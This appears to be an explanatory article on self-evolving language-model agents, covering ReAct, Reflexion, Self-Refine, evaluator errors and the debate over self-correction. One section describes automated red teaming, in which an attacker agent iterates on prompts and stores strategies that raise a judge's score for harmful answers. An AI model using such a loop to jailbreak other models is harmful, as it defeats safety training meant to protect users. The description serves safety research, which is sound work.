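# Self-evolving language-model agents: learning from reflection, skills and experience, and their use in red teaming

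## What it means for a language-model agent to learn from experience

A self-evolving agent is an AI system, built around a language model, that uses its past attempts at tasks to change itself so that it does better later. Most of the agents described here do this by saving text, such as an explanation of why an attempt failed or a program that worked. Adding that text to the model's input on a later attempt changes the agent's behavior, while the model itself stays the same. Two systems from 2023 established this approach. Reflexion writes short reflections on its failures, and Voyager stores working code as reusable skills while it plays the video game Minecraft. Commercial coding assistants now keep similar notes, and security researchers have used the same method to find prompts that make a model break its safety rules.

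### Weights and the context window

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, often many billions of numbers, determine how it continues a given text. Developers set the weights during training, and in ordinary use the weights stay fixed while the input changes. *Context windows*, part of the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, defines the context window as all the text a model can draw on while generating a response, and likens it to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the model was trained on.

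When someone chats with a language model, the program around the model usually stores the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface is stateless by default, so a program has to send the full conversation again with each request. To write the tenth reply in a chat, the model receives the first nine exchanges as text, and any that the program leaves out have no effect on the reply. Likewise, an agent starts a new task afresh unless something carries text over from earlier ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins every session with an empty context window, apart from any instructions and notes the program loads into it.

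A model's accuracy and recall fall as its context window fills, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot, so an agent should not simply load all its past experience, even though several current models accept a million tokens, enough for several novels. A working agent also generates a lot of text that nobody will need again, such as the raw output of old commands. Some step therefore has to choose what to carry over and in what form, and much of the design of self-evolving agents is about that choice.

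### Agents that alternate reasoning and action

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts, sees the result and acts again in a loop. The action might be a web search, a command on a computer or a move in a game. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, with its observations, reasoning, actions and outcome.

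*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version of this loop, on which Reflexion and others built. Researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. ReAct combines them by letting the agent choose each step from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions the environment accepts and L is the set of all pieces of language. An action from A changes something outside the model and brings back an observation. A piece of language from L, which the paper calls a thought, changes nothing outside the model, but it joins the context and so influences the next step. Thoughts let the model record what it has already checked and what to try next. In a household game, an agent without them kept acting as though a pepper shaker were in a sink basin that did not contain it.

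Yao and colleagues tested ReAct mainly with a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, and one to six handwritten example trajectories in the prompt. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the margin was 10 points. The trained agents had learned from between a thousand and a hundred thousand task instances. ReAct did less well at question answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, it got 27.4% exactly right, compared with 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without actions. Of the failed ReAct attempts the team read, 47% were reasoning errors, including cases where the agent kept repeating the same thoughts and actions.

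*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for the ALFWorld gains, attributing them to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task being tested. It found that neither alternating thought and action nor the content of the thoughts accounted for the performance, and that even replacing words with synonyms affected it. This matters for learning from experience because ReAct's examples were already a kind of experience, though people wrote them and nobody revised them. If the contents of the prompt explain so much of an agent's success, an agent that writes and revises its own examples could improve a lot, but it could also appear more capable than it is when the test tasks closely resemble those it has stored.

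### The update loop

A plain ReAct agent accumulates context during an attempt and loses it at the end. A self-evolving agent adds a memory: text or code that sits outside the model's weights and that the program places in the prompt on later attempts. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, draw the line by treating the current trajectory as short-term memory and the agent's written reflections as long-term memory. With M for the long-term memory, one turn of the loop looks like this:

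1. The agent acts according to a policy π(action | observation, M), which gives the probability of each possible action. "Observation" here covers everything the agent has seen and done so far in the current attempt.
2. The attempt leaves a trajectory τ.
3. An evaluator returns feedback f on the attempt.
4. An update rule U produces the new memory: M' = U(M, τ, f).

The next attempt uses π(action | observation, M'). The weights have not changed, so π is the same function, but one of its inputs has changed.

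The evaluator can be the environment (for example, a game that ends in a win), a test that a program passes or fails, a person, or another language model acting as a judge. Its feedback may be a number or a sentence. The simplest update rule U appends a line to a file. More elaborate versions merge entries, correct them and delete old ones, which is called consolidation. In many systems, U is a call to a language model that reads the trajectory and writes the lesson.

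The formula doesn't guarantee that M' is better than M, so many systems add a filter. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a proposer writes candidate prompts, skills or memories, and a selection step accepts the ones that score higher. Ren ran seven such methods on six models, using over ten million model calls. The proposers did produce some helpful candidates, but selection was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones because the scores were too noisy. This suggests that the loop depends heavily on f.

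Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to run the tests for part of a project, and the agent's memory M is empty. The agent runs the tests, sees connection errors and starts editing test code that has nothing wrong with it. This run is τ. The developer explains that the tests need a local copy of Redis, a database program, to be running. That correction is the feedback f, given by a person in words. The agent then saves a note about Redis, which is the update U, and the new memory M' contains that one entry.

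A week later the developer opens a new session. According to Anthropic, the program loads the start of an index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the agent opens the longer notes when it needs them. This time the agent starts Redis first. The note is a text file, so the developer can read it, edit it, or remove the lesson by deleting it. Anthropic also warns that the agent treats such notes as context and may not follow them strictly. In terms of the loop, M shifts the probabilities in π but seldom fixes an action. If the project stops using Redis, the note will cause wasted effort unless U includes a way to retire it.

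### Retries, lessons and changes to the weights

Reports that an agent "improves with experience" can refer to different things. An agent may succeed on its fourth attempt at a task merely because it had four attempts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same task can differ. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, that is about 83%, even though M was empty throughout and the agent learned nothing. An agent's retry baseline is the success it reaches by trying again with no memory of earlier attempts. To show that memory helps on a repeated task, an agent with memory has to beat this baseline.

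Applying a lesson to a new task is harder than reusing it on the same one. An agent that learns the soap is in the second drawer can use that fact when it returns to the same room but not in another house, while a habit of checking closed containers might help in both. To find out whether a lesson transfers, researchers have to test the agent on tasks that played no part in producing it. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve by changing the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control program around a model. They found that such agents can raise their benchmark scores without changing the model's weights, but the gains are unreliable and costly, and they transfer inconsistently.

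The remaining route is to train the model further on what the agent did, which replaces the weights θ with new weights θ'. In a small example from the ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in correct answers. The smallest, with 8 billion weights, then did better on HotpotQA with ReAct than a 62-billion-weight version that relied on prompting alone. Lessons stored in the weights take up no room in the context window, but nobody can remove a wrong one by editing text.

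| | Memory M | Weights θ | Next task | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | empty | same | same | a single attempt |
| Retry with written lessons | grows | same | same | the retry baseline |
| Lessons carried over | grows | same | new | the same agent with an empty memory |
| Further training | may stay empty | new | same or new | the model before training |

Reflexion, in its main experiments, belongs in the second row. Its reflections help the agent with another go at the task that prompted them.

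### What, when, how and where an agent evolves

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to organise this field. Its formal scheme generalises the loop above by updating the whole agent system instead of only M. That system consists of the underlying models, their context (prompts and memory), the available tools, and the architecture that connects these parts. The goal is to find the update rule that gives the highest total score over a sequence of tasks. Because the total includes the early tasks, an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same final level slowly.

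Gao and colleagues count an agent as self-evolving if its updates depend on its own experience, have a lasting effect on how it acts, and come at least partly from exploration or learning that the agent initiates. A plain retry fails the second condition because it has no lasting effect. The Redis note meets the first two, but it is doubtful whether it meets the third, because the developer supplied the lesson without being asked. The survey sets no hard boundary and describes a range from "proto-evolution", which includes prompting driven by feedback, to fully autonomous systems that diagnose and rebuild themselves. It treats full autonomy as an aspiration.

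Four questions then sort the systems:

- **What** evolves: the model's weights, the context, the tools or the architecture. Reflexion changes the context. Voyager also changes its tools, since its stored skills are programs that it can run.
- **When** it evolves: during work on a task or between tasks. Gao and colleagues place Reflexion's method in the first group, although the agent writes its reflections after an attempt has ended, because the task is still the same one.
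- **How** it evolves: by rewards (a category in which they include written criticism as well as numbers), by imitation of good examples, which may be the agent's own past successes, or by variation and selection within a population of agents.
- **Where** it evolves: in general-purpose use, or in a particular domain such as coding, finance or medicine.

The classification can show that two systems with the same label have little in common, but it is less useful for judging whether either works. A later survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), sorts methods by what they update, what feedback they use, what later versions inherit and what external control applies. It finds that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

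### Red teaming as a task for the same loop

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. With language models, the attacker often looks for a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model comply with a request its safety training should lead it to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A judge, often another language model, scores the answers.

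Automated attacks fit the same loop. The target model is the environment, a prompt is an action, the target's reply is the observation, and the judge's score is f. The attacker can make many inexpensive attempts within minutes, loses little when the target refuses, and may learn from the refusal what to change. M can then store descriptions of the approaches that raised the score, as in AutoDAN-Turbo, a red-teaming agent that builds a library of strategies as it runs. Here too, an attacker allowed fifty tries per request will usually report a higher success rate than one allowed a single try, even if neither remembers anything.

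## Learning from failure through written reflection: Reflexion

Reflexion is one of the simplest complete versions of the update loop. After a failed attempt, a language model writes a short explanation of what went wrong and what to do differently, and the program adds that text to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward to make small changes to the model's weights, but a reward of zero doesn't show which step was at fault. A written explanation can identify that step and suggest a replacement, so an agent might learn from a handful of attempts instead of thousands.

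### Three roles and a short memory

Reflexion has three components. The actor is a language model that works on the task, for example as a ReAct agent. The evaluator scores the finished attempt. The self-reflection model is a language model with a different prompt, which asks it to explain the failure. They work together as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task with an empty memory and leaves a trajectory.
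2. The evaluator scores the trajectory. If it accepts the attempt, the loop ends.
3. The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
4. The program appends the reflection to the memory. If the memory is over its limit, the oldest reflection drops out.
5. The environment resets, and the actor starts again with the memory in its prompt.

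The loop repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. In the notation of the update loop, the score is the feedback f, and steps 3 and 4 are the update rule U. Models in 2023 had small context windows, so the agent usually kept at most three reflections for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming. With a limit of three, the agent loses its first reflection after its fourth failure, and no step merges or corrects the stored reflections.

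Step 3 is the hardest because an attempt may contain thirty actions, and the model has to identify which of them caused the failure. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Ideally, the reflection traces a series of wrong actions back to an early mistake and recommends an alternative at that point, but the algorithm does not check whether the reflection has identified the right mistake.

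### The mug and the desk lamp

One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, the set of text-based household tasks. The agent is in a bedroom with two desks, and its task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt, it searches the drawers, then finds both a mug and a lamp on desk 1. It picks up the mug. Its next thought is that it must now find a lamp, although it has just seen one. It goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, records that it has found one, and twice tries to switch it on. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

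In its reflection, the agent concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there first next time. The second attempt takes three actions: the agent goes to desk 1, picks up the mug and turns on the lamp.

This reflection's diagnosis is doubtful. Looking for the mug first did no harm, and on the successful attempt the agent again took the mug before it touched the lamp. The first attempt failed because the agent overlooked a lamp it had seen and then imagined another one. The reflection mentions neither mistake. Its useful part was the fact that desk 1 has a lamp. So an agent can succeed after a reflection that misdescribes the failure, and the success is only weak evidence that the explanation was right.

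### The experiments of 2023

Shinn and colleagues ran a ReAct agent based on GPT-3 in 134 ALFWorld environments. The game signals only when a task is complete, so the agent needed a rule for detecting failing attempts. It stopped and reflected if it had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. With this rule, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 trials, 22 percentage points more than the same agent without reflection. The reflections removed most cases in which the agent acted as though it held an object it had never picked up. They also let the agent search a large room over several trials, because it could note where it had already looked.

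The question-answering experiment used 100 questions from HotPotQA. After each attempt, the program compared the answer with the correct one and told the agent only whether it matched. The agent kept trying until it had failed three times in a row. The accuracy of a ReAct agent that could search Wikipedia rose from 39% to 51% with GPT-4, from 26% to 38% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 30% to 55% with the older text-davinci-003. A second version tested only the agent's reasoning by giving it the relevant passages with the question, and accuracy rose by 12 to 17 percentage points.

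Another comparison on HotPotQA tests the value of the written reflection most directly. Shinn and colleagues first showed the agent only its most recent trajectory before the next attempt, then added the reflection. Adding the reflection raised accuracy by 8 points more than the trajectory alone had, a difference of only eight answers on the 100 questions tested. The trajectory already contained every fact the reflection could draw on, so the result suggests that putting the lesson into words has some value of its own.

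On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python, Reflexion solved 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. The agent wrote up to six tests of its own, ran its program against them and reflected if any failed. The benchmark's hidden tests scored only its final program. On 40 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode, the number solved rose from three (7.5%) to six (15%). Reflexion did worse than GPT-4 alone on MBPP, another Python benchmark, where the agent's own tests more often passed a wrong program.

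These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and people sometimes misquote them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the 91% with a baseline of 67%, a gain of 24 points, whereas the gain in the original comparison was 11. Current models also make fewer mistakes for reflection to correct. In *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), two of the twelve models tested solved all 81 difficult programming tasks on the first attempt.

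### What retrying achieves without any memory

Reflexion's gains have to be compared with the gains from retrying without reflection. If tries are independent, an agent that succeeds on 40% of them has a 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, chance of succeeding at least once in three. A rise from 40% to 78% over three trials might therefore have nothing to do with the agent's reflections.

In practice, retrying usually achieves less than this because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on half of its tasks and no chance on the rest. It solves 40% on the first try, but three tries bring it only to about 50%. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect when it tested a GPT-4o-mini agent on 100 HotPotQA questions with no memory between attempts. The agent got 36% right on the first attempt and 50% after five, while the formula would predict 89%. Researchers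 can't reliably calculate the retry baseline from the first-attempt score, so they have to run it.

Shinn and colleagues tested retrying without reflection in two of their three main experiments. In ALFWorld, the baseline agent reset and started again at the points where Reflexion would have reflected. It stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, while Reflexion kept improving. In HotPotQA, the retrying agents never solved a question they had failed the first time, even with temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, set to 0.7. Taken at face value, both results favor reflection, because further attempts without it had stopped helping.

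In the original HotPotQA experiment, retries alone recovered none of the questions that the agent had first got wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the later rerun, in which they recovered 14 of 64. With full use of reflections, the rerun's agent scored 49%, one point lower than with retries alone. The rerun used a different model and configuration, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the baseline's lack of recoveries was peculiar to one setup.

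Reflexion solved 91% of the HumanEval problems in Python, compared with 80% for a single answer from GPT-4. *MAR* (2025), which set out to replicate the experiment, describes the protocol as an initial attempt, one reflection and one retry. Two independent tries at 80% would give 96% if the agent could always recognise a correct program, so the rise to 91% doesn't show how much the reflection contributed. On 50 hard problems in Rust, retrying with test results but no reflection gave no gain, which is some evidence that reflection helps.

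### Later tests against retries

Bai and colleagues also ran the most direct test of Reflexion against its retry baseline. In each pair of runs, both agents shared a first attempt. If it failed, one agent retried with reflections and the other with nothing added, up to six attempts in total. The tasks were 640 small browser exercises from the MiniWoB benchmark and 100 purchases in WebShop, the simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage solved.

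| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

Of the six differences, only the 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is clearly too large for chance variation among the tasks to explain. The two losses, both with GLM-4.7-FlashX, could be noise. All three models are small and inexpensive, and stronger ones may behave differently. Even so, the same reflection procedure can help one model a lot and another not at all on the same tasks.

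Cheng and colleagues tested newer and mostly stronger models on harder tasks. Each agent had to write a program that solves an optimization problem by a prescribed method, which passes information back and forth between a master problem and several subproblems. A separate model read the code to check that it used the method. Across the twelve models, 119 first attempts failed. On the second attempt, agents that reflected solved 94 of these, while agents that started afresh solved 67. By the tenth attempt the counts were 117 and 110, so reflection mostly reduced the number of attempts needed.

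Reflection worked best when the feedback named the defect. After the code reader had rejected a program and explained why, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the agent learned only that its solution wasn't good enough, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 25 of 64. The overall advantage may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The reflecting agents also received their previous code, which may have helped by itself. And much of the advantage came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which kept labelling solutions as optimal without proving it. If that error didn't count as a failure, the advantage on the second attempt would shrink from 27 cases to 8.

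Methods given the same number of attempts can also use very different numbers of tokens. In the study by Bai and colleagues, Reflexion used about 78,500 tokens per task on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, while plain retrying used about 21,700. In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) set a fixed dollar budget and compared Reflexion with a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, retried after each wrong answer. Across HotPotQA, HumanEval and an arithmetic puzzle, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, the simple prompt did better for the money, although they expected Reflexion to overtake it on HumanEval with a larger budget.

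The strength of a retry baseline depends on how much the retries differ. Potamitis and Arora found that a higher temperature made retrying more successful on the arithmetic puzzle. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) included a baseline called warming, which starts at temperature zero and raises the temperature with each trial. In the ALFWorld rerun by Bai and colleagues, about 38% of attempts without reflections exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions, compared with 11% of attempts with reflections. No exact repeat succeeded. Some of Reflexion's benefit may therefore come from changing the prompt, which makes the agent less likely to repeat itself regardless of the lesson's content.

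### Self-Refine and revision without outside feedback

*Self-Refine* (2023) describes a method often confused with Reflexion. One model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, repeating the process until it meets a stopping condition. A typical use is polishing a reply in a conversation. A Reflexion agent instead completes a whole attempt, receives a score, and starts over with a lesson in memory. The score can give the model new information, such as that a lamp failed to switch on, whereas a Self-Refine critic relies only on the draft and the model's own knowledge.

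The evidence on such revision is mostly discouraging for tasks with a right answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people who revised their own work, and found that on objective tasks a model's revision behaves much like generating a new answer. If so, a fair test would compare revision with generating more answers. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) had already argued for this comparison for reasoning methods in general, including Reflexion, and concluded that self-evaluation was promising but that models were not yet good at it.

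*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the comparison with confidence intervals, using three small models (1.5 to 7 billion weights) and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. No method received feedback on whether its answer was correct. The baseline sampled several answers and returned the most common one, using the same number of generated tokens. With the largest model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 and 6.3 points below this baseline on the two benchmarks. A version of Reflexion that always reflected, without first judging its own answer, scored 5.5 and 10.1 points below it. These results suggest that an agent shouldn't use tokens on reflection when it has learned nothing new since its last attempt. They don't count against Reflexion in ALFWorld or in programming, where the environment supplies real feedback.

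### Where Reflexion failed

Shinn and colleagues found that Reflexion did not help starchat-beta, a small open model, on HumanEval, even with tests to run. The model solved 26% of the problems with or without reflection, averaged over eight runs. They concluded that the ability to write useful corrections emerges only in larger models. Mirzaei tested the published procedure, in which a model judges its own answer before reflecting. The smallest model judged itself correct on all 300 questions, so it never reflected and the loop always ended after one attempt.

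The WebShop failure in the original paper has a different cause. Shinn and colleagues ran 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because the agent with reflections showed no sign of improving. Its reflections were not helpful. They attributed this to the varied behavior WebShop requires, as a shopper may have to try quite different search terms before the right product appears. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the agent can see its options in the descriptions of the room.

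This is understandable, because the self-reflection model works from the trajectory and so has evidence only about what the agent has already tried. When an attempt reveals a list of unopened drawers, the reflection can recommend opening them. The trajectory of a failed search doesn't list the searches that would have worked, so the model has to guess. Reflexion then adds the reflection to the prompt, which steers the next attempt towards one explanation of the failure. If that explanation is wrong, later attempts may stay close to the same mistake. Reflexion also has no step that sets aside attempts for exploration, which means trying something partly to find out what happens, even when another option currently looks better.

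One of the WebShop cases that Bai and colleagues describe shows the contrast well. An agent had to buy a foundation for sensitive skin in a particular shade, but it bought the wrong product in the right shade. With Reflexion, it looked at another product on the second attempt without selecting the shade, then returned to the first product for all four remaining attempts. A second agent, after the same first attempt, had to divide its five remaining attempts among competing plans. It assigned three to finding a different product, two to rechecking the current one and none to repeating the purchase, and it succeeded on the next attempt.

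This second agent used VEX², a method proposed by Bai and colleagues. A language model reads the record of failures and the number of attempts left, writes several alternative plans and assigns each a number of attempts. The agent solved more tasks than plain retrying in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The gains ranged from 1.6 to 17 points, and four of them were clearly above zero.

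Further evidence for the exploration problem comes from an experiment in which reflections were always written but sometimes hidden from the agent. In ALFWorld, an agent that always saw its reflections reached 76% by the third attempt and then stopped improving. One that saw them about three-quarters of the time ended at 81%, and one without any reflections ended at 75%. These differences in final score are within the margin of error. The specific tasks solved are more telling: the agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that the agent without reflections missed, but failed 13 that the other solved.

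### Reflection in current agents

Reflexion's central step has become a common component of agents in 2025 and 2026, though they seldom run the method exactly as published. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents it as a standard extension of the loop in which an agent checks its work and tries again. In its example, a coding agent edits the wrong function, then notes before its next try that the error began in an import. Some designers also move the reflection inside a single attempt. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) does so for puzzles in which the agent must infer a rule from a few solved examples. Running a candidate rule on those examples gives exact feedback. If the rule fails badly, the agent can stop refining it and use a summary of the failure to start fresh searches for a different pattern. These searches supply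 some of the exploration that Reflexion lacks.

Reflecting in the middle of an attempt doesn't always help. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) built a version of Reflexion that checks its progress after every action and keeps up to three reflections. On 250 commands involving several household devices, it did about as well as ReAct, but worse than the plain model for five of the six models tested. Many of these commands need only the right list of device actions, which a good model can produce in one go. Results on a small set of fault-recovery tasks were mixed, with differences well inside the error bars.

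Other systems turn reflections into longer-lasting memory. In *EpiCon* (2026), by Zeng, Hua and colleagues, an agent that answers questions about images gets up to five attempts, and after each one a small model revises a written note and a selection of the image regions that support it. The lessons then go into a bank that other agents can consult. With the coding agent Codex as the host, the score on a visual mathematics benchmark rose from 20% to 41%, but the comparison agent had only one attempt, so an unknown part of the gain comes from retrying. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) trains the model itself, rewarding it for reflections that lead to a successful second attempt.

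## Where the feedback comes from and what happens when it is wrong

Reflexion can learn from a failure only if its evaluator detects it. In a benchmark, researchers can compare each answer with a stored solution. An agent in ordinary use rarely has a stored solution, so it must rely on weaker evidence, such as an error message, a test it wrote itself or another model's opinion. That evidence is sometimes wrong, and the agent may then learn the wrong lesson.

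### What each evaluator can detect

Evaluators differ mainly in the information available to them.

| Evaluator | Information it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | the actual effects of each action | an action can run without errors and still be the wrong one |
| Hidden correct answer | the solution itself | rarely exists outside benchmarks |
| Self-written tests | how a program behaves on a few inputs | the tests may be wrong or miss the bug |
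| LLM judge | the task and the record of the attempt | the judge may make the same mistakes as the agent |
| Person | knowledge of what the task is for | a person has time to grade only a few attempts |

Reflexion got its feedback from the correct answers on HotpotQA and from tests the agent wrote itself on programming tasks. In ALFWorld, it used a handwritten rule to detect failing attempts and also tried a language model in place of the rule. Voyager used a language model to check whether a Minecraft task was complete.

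An evaluator can accept an attempt that failed (a false pass) or reject one that succeeded (a false fail). In Reflexion, a false pass ends the loop, so the agent submits a wrong answer and never reflects on it. After a false fail, the agent looks for a mistake it didn't make and may change something that worked.

### Reflexion's tests of its own code

Reflexion's programming results show both errors, because the benchmarks' hidden tests reveal where the agent's own tests were wrong. All figures in the table are percentages.

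| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed the agent's tests | Right, among programs that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1.4 | 40 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16.3 | 59 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13 | 37 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16 | 51 |

Shinn and colleagues attribute Reflexion's poor result on MBPP in Python to false passes. These can explain why Reflexion didn't improve on GPT-4 alone, but not why it scored three points lower. A false pass leaves the first program in place, which is also what GPT-4 alone would have submitted. Unless the two runs differed by chance, the agent must have turned some correct programs into wrong ones. It had many chances to do so, since 59% of the programs that failed its tests were correct. Shinn and colleagues considered false fails the lesser problem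 because the agent can recognize a bad test and leave its program alone, but it may not have done so often enough on MBPP.

The Rust version of MBPP had the same rate of false passes, yet Reflexion gained 4.5 points on it, probably because GPT-4 started from a lower score in Rust. With a false-pass rate of 16%, only about 84% of programs would be correct even if all of them passed the agent's tests. GPT-4 alone scored 80% in Python, leaving about 4 points to gain, and 71% in Rust, leaving 13. Tests of the same quality may therefore do little for an agent that is already good at programming, so an agent needs better tests as it improves.

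Shinn and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using the 50 hard Rust problems from HumanEval. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. Reflection without tests lowered this to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. Tests without reflection left the score at 60%. The tests and the compiler caught errors, but the agent's fixes didn't address them. With both, the agent solved 68%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the experiment is weak evidence that reflection and tests help only when combined.

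### The dispute over self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that earlier gains in reasoning, including Reflexion's, depended on telling the model when its answer was wrong. They called revision without this outside information "intrinsic self-correction" and argued that it is the fairer test, since anyone who already has the correct answer doesn't need the model's.

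In one set of experiments, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as they matched. GPT-4's accuracy on the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion study rose from 49% to 59% in this version, but fell to 43% when GPT-4 had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, its accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the correct answers and fell to 89.0% without them.

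Access to the correct answers helps even if the model's criticism is worthless. The program never revises a right answer, so accuracy can't fall, and on a multiple-choice test the model can try another option after each wrong answer. On one such test of common sense, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the correct answers. Without them it dropped to 38.1% after one round, partly because asking it to look for problems pushed it towards another plausible option. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct.

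Huang and colleagues also found that outside information can enter more subtly, through the feedback prompt. In one of the Self-Refine experiments, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to find the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, the model's first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. The earlier gain had come from the clearer instruction in the feedback prompt.

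The objection doesn't affect Reflexion's results in ALFWorld or programming, where the agent had other feedback. Even on HotpotQA, the agents that retried without reflection also learned which answers were wrong, so the correct answers can't by themselves explain why the reflecting agents did better. But the HotpotQA scores are higher than an agent could achieve in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues recommend using outside feedback where it exists, such as the results of running a program.

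### Whether reasoning models can correct themselves

Those experiments used models from 2023. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and might therefore be better at finding their own errors.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models, and gives a useful formula. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the fraction of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the fraction of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

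(1 − A)R − AH.

A model that starts at 95% accuracy and repairs 40% of its errors gains 2 percentage points. It loses that gain if it also changes 2.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. So a model can become better at finding errors and still lose accuracy by revising, because it has fewer errors left to find.

The results for reasoning models are mixed. On GSM8K, revision corrected 130 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's wrong answers and made 44 right ones wrong, a gain of 6.5 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5%, then corrected 27 answers and made 31 wrong. The Phi result is an unreliable test of revision because about half of the model's first attempts hit a token limit before the reasoning was complete. The same model gained 7.3 points on questions about cause and effect. Across all 82 combinations of model and benchmark, which include many non-reasoning models, revision lowered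 accuracy in 39. Some of the large gains also reflect poor first answers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K.

Other recent work also suggests that the effect of self-correction depends on the task and the model. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains both with and without outside sources, but steadier gains with them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that researchers should ask which tasks benefit instead of whether self-correction works in general. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, including reasoning models, longer reasoning during self-correction was associated with lower accuracy beyond some point. Huang and colleagues' general conclusion no longer holds for every model and task, but a reasoning model's decision to revise is still not a reliable sign that its first answer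 was wrong.

A much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, may need less help from an evaluator when it can watch what its actions do. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), it made series of 20 attempts at physical tasks, such as fitting a peg into a hole, and revised its memory after each attempt. In the last five attempts of each series, its average score was 71.2 without this memory, 90.0 when it wrote the memory without seeing its official results, and 98.0 when it saw them. The effect of seeing the results varied by task. The success rate rose from 25% to 65% for installing a gear but fell from 60% to 30% for tightening a nut. With only one series per task and condition, some of this variation is probably chance.

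### Learning without correct labels

A mistaken verdict can do more damage when an agent carries lessons over to new tasks. In Reflexion it affects one task, but a mistaken lesson stored in lasting memory can affect every later task in which the agent consults it. Two 2025 studies tested how much this matters and seem to disagree.

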